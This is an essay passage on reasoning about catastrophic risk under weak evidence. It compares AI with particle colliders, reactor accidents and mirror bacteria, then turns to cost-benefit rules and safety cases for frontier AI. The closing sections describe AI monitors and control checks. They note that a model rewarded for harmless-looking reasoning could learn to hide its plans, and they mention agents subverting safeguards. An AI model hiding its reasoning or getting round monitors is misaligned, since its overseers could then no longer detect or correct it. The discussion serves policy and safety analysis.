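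Physicists dealt with this by looking for places where even fast products would stop. Electrically charged black holes would slow down inside the Earth. Neutral ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, yet those stars have survived for a very long time. For strangelets, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) used collisions between cosmic rays in open space, some of which produce slow debris. Stars forming from that debris would have absorbed any strangelets and exploded, and astronomers see too few explosions for that to happen often.

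All these fixes depend on assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues noted that strangelets that last just over a ten-millionth of a second could decay before reaching a star but still do harm at RHIC. They found such loopholes implausible and relied mainly on theory.

The Earth's own survival may be even weaker evidence, because nobody would be here to record its destruction, an effect called the anthropic shadow. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

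### Whether AI has a natural experiment

A similar argument for AI would need observable results from large numbers of systems at least as capable as the ones people plan to build. People have had billions of conversations with chatbots without a catastrophe, which is strong evidence that the ordinary use of present models very rarely causes one. But this evidence doesn't extend to a model more capable than any before it, just as the cosmic-ray argument wouldn't extend to a collider with more energy than any cosmic ray.

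Human evolution is a natural experiment in which one species became much more capable than the rest. Many large mammals died out after humans arrived, which is why some forecasters worry about AI. But this is only one case, and natural selection shaped humans to compete for resources, while developers can try to train AI not to. Companies and governments are a more reassuring comparison, because they can do far more than any individual and have not wiped out humanity. However, they need people to run them, and an advanced AI might not.

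Astronomers have also seen no sign of alien AI spreading through the galaxy. This could mean that AI seldom escapes its makers' control, but it could also mean that there are no alien civilisations nearby, or that AI which destroys its makers usually doesn't spread to other stars.

The remaining argument is that each new AI system differs only slightly from the last. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar argument when they wrote that the laws of physics were unlikely to break down in conditions only slightly beyond those already explored. AI developers can reasonably say the same about a small improvement to a well-tested model. The argument is weaker for AI because nobody has a theory that predicts which changes will have only small effects. Betley and colleagues, for example, found that training a model on flawed code made it malicious on other subjects, which they had not expected.

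### When a tiny probability is too high

Kent thought the collider reviewers had handled the physics better than the risk. Dar and colleagues had concluded that the chance of ten years of the RHIC collider quickly destroying the Earth was at most two in 100 million, and called this limit safe and stringent. With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 120 deaths on average. Kent argued that nobody would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people.

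The most cautious limit on the risk in the Brookhaven review was one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In their first draft, the reviewers had put this limit at one in 10,000 and said that it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the comment and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the original version, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

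These figures are upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. His test was whether people would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit. If they would not, the limit alone cannot reassure them, though other arguments might.

To decide how low the risk should be, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. The same standard, applied to the whole population, gives a limit of about $10^{-15}$ a year. He suggested $10^{-22}$ when also counting the future generations who would never be born.

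Many people would find this too strict. It leaves out the benefits of an experiment, and Kent admitted that a small chance of a very useful discovery could offset a small chance of disaster. Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid, which might cause human extinction about once in a billion years. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk is a poor reason to add an avoidable one. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

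The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 equals about 0.005% a year. That is 50,000 times the asteroid risk and about 50 billion times Kent's limit of $10^{-15}$, and an estimate that high would have ended a collider project.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have another problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate in a report is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

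$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is:

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

A reasonable estimate of the risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance of a mistake in the report.

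Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand is an optimistic error rate. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all checked as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of its lithium fuel. At the LHC, a magnet assembly failed in a 2007 test because of a simple imbalance of forces that engineers had missed in four reviews.

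The argument that colliders would not create dangerous black holes also had to be revised, as Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN's reviewers then relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate, until a prominent physicist questioned it in 2004. The 2008 review added the argument from dense stars.

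The conclusion survived each time, which can be read in opposite ways. The LHC may have been safe for several independent reasons, so that a flaw in one argument hardly mattered. Johnson instead suspects that the reviewers were looking for a way to reach the answer they wanted. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, and one of them, John Ellis, later described such reviews as "a foregone conclusion". But Ellis could have said this because he found the cosmic-ray argument overwhelming.

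Using several arguments reduces the chance of a mistake, as long as their flaws are independent. Ord and colleagues praised the 2008 analysis for its layers of argument but still thought it should not be the final word. CERN went ahead with the LHC. The arguments also depend on the machine, so when physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov redid the black-hole analysis for it in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

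### Confident claims about AI

The same formula applies to arguments about AI. Suppose the risk would be 5% if a particular argument turned out to be flawed. That figure is the median answer AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, but any other would illustrate the point.

| Risk according to the argument | Overall risk with a 10% chance of a flaw | Overall risk with a 30% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
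| One in a million | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |

The possibility of a mistake hardly changes the moderate estimate, but it raises the lowest one at least 5,000-fold. Anyone who thinks the risk is one in a million therefore needs either an almost perfect argument or a good reason to think the risk would be tiny even if the argument failed. The possibility of a mistake should also make someone who was 95% sure of catastrophe less confident. Allowing a 30% chance that their argument is flawed raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 5% to 32%.

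The result for the low estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5% risk if the argument fails. A sceptic who put that risk at 0.01%, and the chance of the argument failing at 10%, would get a total risk of about one in 90,000. This is about 11 times the original figure but far below 0.5%. The formula gives no way to choose between 5% and 0.01%.

People can also easily count the same doubt twice when they use the formula. It corrects the result of a particular argument, but a superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for the chance of being wrong. If so, that estimate needs no further correction.

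This test is easier to apply to the market argument. Ord and colleagues give the efficient market hypothesis as an example of a theory that can be inadequate for a given problem. If someone concludes from calm prices that the risk is one in a million, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that prices don't measure it at all.

### Reactor accidents

Engineers had more data on nuclear reactors, but no large commercial reactor had melted down when the US government began a study of the danger in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and his team published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. They began with possible failures, such as a broken pipe, and asked in turn whether each safety system would work. They estimated the chance of each failure from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts had failed, then multiplied the probabilities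 along each path to a meltdown.

The team estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years. In a summary for the public, they said that 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, about the same as meteorites.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, the group reported that the method was valuable but that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, and they criticised the summary for describing the full report poorly. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

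Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though it released little radiation. American commercial reactors had run for a total of roughly 500 years, so the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown by then. The accident supported the reviewers' warning about uncertainty, although one accident can't prove an estimate wrong. It also supported the study's finding that small leaks and human errors could be more dangerous than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. The study's method turned out to be better at finding weaknesses than at measuring the total risk, and regulators still use it.

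Carlsmith's six steps towards an AI catastrophe have the same structure as one of Rasmussen's paths. Rasmussen could look up how often valves stuck, while Carlsmith had to rely on judgment for every step. Better records of AI incidents could eventually supply some of the missing numbers, but mostly for the early steps.

### Altered genes and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice called for a halt to some research before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. In the early 1970s, they learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974, Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

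About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had almost no data on the danger. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions matched the suspected risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing some experiments, such as those with highly dangerous microbes. The US government issued similar rules in 1976.

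Researchers then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The government relaxed its rules as such evidence accumulated. The pause delayed research only briefly, so overestimating the danger would have done little harm.

The recent warning about mirror bacteria is stricter. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in Science, warns that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that viruses which normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause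 lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so the evidence comes from studies of mirror proteins and ordinary bacteria. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the processing that helps the immune system recognise invaders, and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should be able to as well. The paper calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gives no probability of disaster.

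They nevertheless recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that this would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would allow research on mirror molecules to continue. Their warning is more credible because some had hoped to build such organisms themselves and most were sceptical of the danger at first. Two of the 38 authors say in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that the technology could be 10 to 30 years away. Several authors planned meetings in France, Britain and Singapore for 2025 so that others could examine the findings, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024).

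In 2024, a critic could have used Cowen's test to dismiss this warning, because the warning came with no tested model of the catastrophe and nobody had previously completed a thorough analysis of the risk. But it did set out a mechanism that other biologists could check step by step.

### Shared standards and disagreements

A detailed mechanism mattered in all five cases. The investigators also asked what evidence would already exist if the danger were real. The Moon's survival is evidence that high-energy particle collisions are safe, because cosmic rays have struck it for billions of years without destroying it. The absence of past mirror-life epidemics is not evidence either way, because evolution could not have produced mirror bacteria from existing life.

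Critics of several assessments also objected to experts judging their own projects. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help assess its risks, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposed to run it. Ord and colleagues recommended that one team look for danger while another tries to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other's work. Finding independent reviewers is difficult when almost everyone who understands a subject works in it. According to Johnson, CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for research.

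People disagreed most about who had to prove their case. Physicists ran the colliders because they found no plausible way for a disaster to happen, whereas Adamala and colleagues want to prevent mirror bacteria because they found no good reason to rule one out. The difference is partly that established physics counted against a collider disaster, while known biology made a mirror-life disaster plausible. Adamala and colleagues also thought scientists would give up little by not making mirror bacteria, since they could get most of the benefits in other ways, and they knew that nobody could recall a bacterium once it had spread.

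AI fits neither precedent well. No established theory rules out a catastrophe, and AI agents have already shown some of the behaviour people fear, but stopping would mean giving up enormous benefits. The lack of reliable probabilities doesn't settle the matter either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. It argues that people often have to rely on rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. Some fear that any wild claim could then stop any project. The paper's standard reply to this fear is stronger for AI than for colliders, because the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

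In the biological cases, researchers could look for evidence that the risk was low without creating the hazard they feared. They could test weakened bacteria, and they can study how the immune system responds to mirror molecules without building a mirror organism. AI researchers can also test weaker models, but they don't yet know which results will hold for stronger ones.

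## How much evidence is needed before acting

Two people can agree that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about whether to halt AI development, because the right decision also depends on how harmful it would be to halt unnecessarily or to continue when a halt was needed. Cowen's demand for confirmed research before a halt therefore rests partly on how he weighs those two harms.

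Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

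Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Heather Douglas, who revived the debate in 2000, pointed out that scientists have to make some of these decisions during the research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as showing tumours risks a false alarm, and not counting them risks missing a danger. Douglas thinks the consequences of these errors should affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that nobody should treat a wish for a particular result as evidence for it.

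Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $M$ the cost of ignoring it if it is, and $F$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is the better choice if $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a real danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, people should respond once they are more than 5% confident that it is real. In the earlier example, silence lowered a person's confidence from 10% to 8.6% if signals were hard to produce and to 1.2% if they were almost certain to appear. That person should still respond in the first case but not in the second. Someone who wants to be 95% confident before responding is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

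### Cheap and expensive precautions

Most precautions only reduce a danger. If $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe, $e$ the fraction of that chance that a precaution removes, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost of the precaution, it pays when:

$$p\,e\,L > C$$

US government agencies value each life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, without counting deaths in other countries. One hypothetical measure to reduce the risk is a $1 billion programme of outside testing. A far more expensive one is a long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion in lost growth.

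| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Share of the risk the testing must remove | Share of the risk the halt must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | 0.03% | Over 100% |
| 1% | $34 trillion | 0.003% | 29% |
| 10% | $340 trillion | 0.0003% | 2.9% |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, which is enough to change whether the halt is worth its cost. At 0.1%, the halt isn't worth it even if it removes the whole risk, while at 10% it needs to remove only a small part. The testing is worth its cost at all three probabilities if it removes at least 0.03% of the risk.

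This makes it almost too easy for cheap measures to pass the rule. Nobody has measured how much outside testing lowers the chance of extinction, and the stakes are so high that supporters of a useless programme could justify it by claiming that it lowers that chance slightly. A measure can also do harm, for example if a company believes a dangerous model is safe because it passed weak tests. For cheap measures, evidence that they work is therefore more useful than a better estimate of the danger.

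Better estimates can be worth a great deal when a measure is expensive. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and that the halt would remove a tenth of it. The average risk is about 5%, so the halt is worth about $17 trillion and costs $10 trillion. If research could first show which figure was right, the government would order the halt only if the risk was 10%. Its expected gain would rise from about $7 trillion to $12 trillion, so the research would be worth up to $5 trillion if it produced the answer before a catastrophe.

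### How much Jones would spend

In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In the 2025 paper, he takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. In his main example, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations.

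In a draft dated March 2025, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years. He then varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations and gets an average of 8.1%, although a third of the simulations give zero. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The main result fails the simple rule above. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. According to the draft, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The draft's equations seem to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting all ten years of cost, and leaving everything else in his formula unchanged, gives much lower figures:

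| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly share of GDP, draft formula | Yearly share of GDP, all costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Once all the costs are counted, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% over the decade, instead of 0.24%. For people who care about their descendants, it is also worthwhile at 1%. When Jones adds the welfare of one future generation as large as today's population, his spending figure rises to 29.5% of GDP. The corrected figure is about 4.9%.

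In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones still writes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. In January 2026, he told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that the right amount "is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". That could be true even if the risk is only 1%, because his formula treats all safety spending as equally unpromising at the start, and a well-chosen project might do much better. Under the formula, the first $1 billion would remove about 0.0012% of the risk, less than half of what the testing programme needs at that probability.

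### Irreversible harm and gradual adoption

Besides spending money to reduce a risk, society can adopt the technology more slowly. In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, if a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows.

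A small example shows why it matters whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a technology is worth $20 trillion if it is safe, including $2 trillion in the first year. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and people will find out within a year whether or not they use it. If it is dangerous and they have already adopted it, they lose $100 trillion. Adopting it now is worth $8 trillion on average:

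$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 100 = 8$$

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of producing $20 trillion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and a year's wait would reveal which. Adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is better. Waiting gives up the first $2 trillion but avoids the disaster, so it is worth $0.9 \times 18$, or $16.2 trillion. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only $5 trillion, adopting it now would be worth $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 5$, or $17.5 trillion, and waiting would be a mistake.

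Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage a technology could do grows with its productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies will adopt it too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Taxing every industry at the same rate helps but generally doesn't fix the problem, because the danger differs between industries.

The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a more powerful AI would be safe. Waiting is more useful if researchers spend the time testing safeguards, or if companies first use the technology where they can reverse mistakes.

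### When precautions carry risks of their own

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists set out a strong version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

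The weak version is hard to dispute, and it rules out dismissing AI risk just because nobody has proved it. But it gives little guidance on what to do, since people can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against doing anything not proven safe forbids both an activity and a ban on it. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe, some patients die while they wait. Sunstein argues that people often miss this because they overlook the dangers of a precaution when they are focused on the danger that frightens them.

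A halt to AI has the same problem. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. If that delay also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million of the world's eight billion people on average, so it would be slightly better than no delay. But a delay could raise the risk if only the careful companies paused.

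Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, under which governments should sometimes guard against the worst outcome even if they can't estimate its probability, as long as they consider the costs. Extinction from AI is an obvious candidate. The principle is less helpful if delaying AI might also lead to a catastrophe, for example by leaving people without a defence against a pandemic.

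### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. He called for policy based on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Also in 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse or highly restrictive.

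Casper and his co-authors separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because many of those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having independent experts assess the risks. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required these assessments.

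A strong argument for requiring companies to document dangers before there is much evidence of them is that companies might not do so otherwise. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers in emails or reports, since opponents could use those records in court. Without a duty to keep records, a company with a dangerous product might have almost no documents about the danger. If a government waits to see such documents before requiring them, it could wait indefinitely.

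Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. The wording is similar, but people who oppose a bad law for good reasons would ask for evidence too. It is more relevant that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of registering models practically negligible, which is plausible, but independent assessments take experts' time and can delay a release.

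By 2025, the two sides had moved closer together. In a Science article that year, Bommasani and a larger group wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. They supported testing before release, more transparency and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much to restrict AI before that evidence is available.

Governments that act early on AI risk may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report describes two ways to ease it: agreeing in advance what evidence will trigger stricter measures, and making developers show that a model is safe before they release it.

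After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California. In their June 2025 report, they counted models, simulations and experience with other technologies as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. AI still lacks the well-tested theory that makes such a prediction possible. The experts didn't endorse the most extreme warnings, but said that doing nothing would have extremely serious consequences if those warnings were right. They recommended transparency, independent assessment and incident reporting.

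Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of extinction and prefer to build resilience. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they recommend measures that limit damage whatever its source, such as stronger computer security, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave many people dependent on a few systems.

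Much of the spending on resilience would be worthwhile even if AI is harmless. If a country spends $10 billion on defences against pandemics and prevents $12 billion of damage from natural ones, the spending is justified whatever the risk from AI. But resilience works best against disasters that leave people alive and able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and their case for resilience is much weaker if it doesn't.

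### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Governments normally have to show that a product is dangerous before they restrict it. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release. If a developer can't explain why the system is safe enough, the missing evidence is a reason to stop.

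Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. An operator must identify what could go wrong, explain how it will prevent each accident and support the explanation with evidence. A regulator can then challenge each part.

A safety case can also become a way to justify what its writers already believe. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. It attributed these to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, an argument from silence that the safety case's writers had relied on.

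OpenAI endorsed safety cases in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a further pause in training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers complete structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

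The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests and keep records that agents can't alter. Monitors should automatically pause a run before a misbehaving agent does harm. Several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said in November 2026 that the company also requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal use or public release.

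A company sets these rules itself and can change them. A law can make checks compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The audits produce evidence about a tool, but the law sets no passing score, so no one has to show that the tool is fair.

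The law also leaves employers to judge whether it covers their software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't apply to them. A law on safety cases for AI would need to define clearly which models it covers, or the lack of a published case would be just as hard to interpret.

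### What evidence could be enough

Nobody can run enough tests to show that the risk of a catastrophe is tiny, so a safety case needs other arguments. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out several in a 2024 paper. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe even if it tries. This can be convincing for a weak model, but it stops being true as models improve. Developers can argue instead that their safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model wouldn't try to do harm.

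OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine some of these arguments. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

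The claim about attempts during internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if monitors would miss most of them. This is why the September guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its plans instead of abandoning them.

Assessors also need enough access to find problems that the company has missed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo can publish a conclusion that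 OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, which would make it harder for readers to judge whether the conclusion is right.

Outside checks can find problems even after a company is satisfied. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with no internet access and tighter security. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research said three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. These vulnerabilities don't prove that the training was unsafe, since other safeguards might have held, but they are a reason not to let a developer be the only judge of its own safety case.

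A strict standard also puts a company that adopts it alone at a competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause when it proposed on 30 November that the whole industry agree on limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

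Even a very good safety case would leave some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Aviation regulators set limits on catastrophic failures before a manufacturer applies for approval of an aircraft. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, by contrast, the managers who can veto a training run all work for the company that wants to carry it out.
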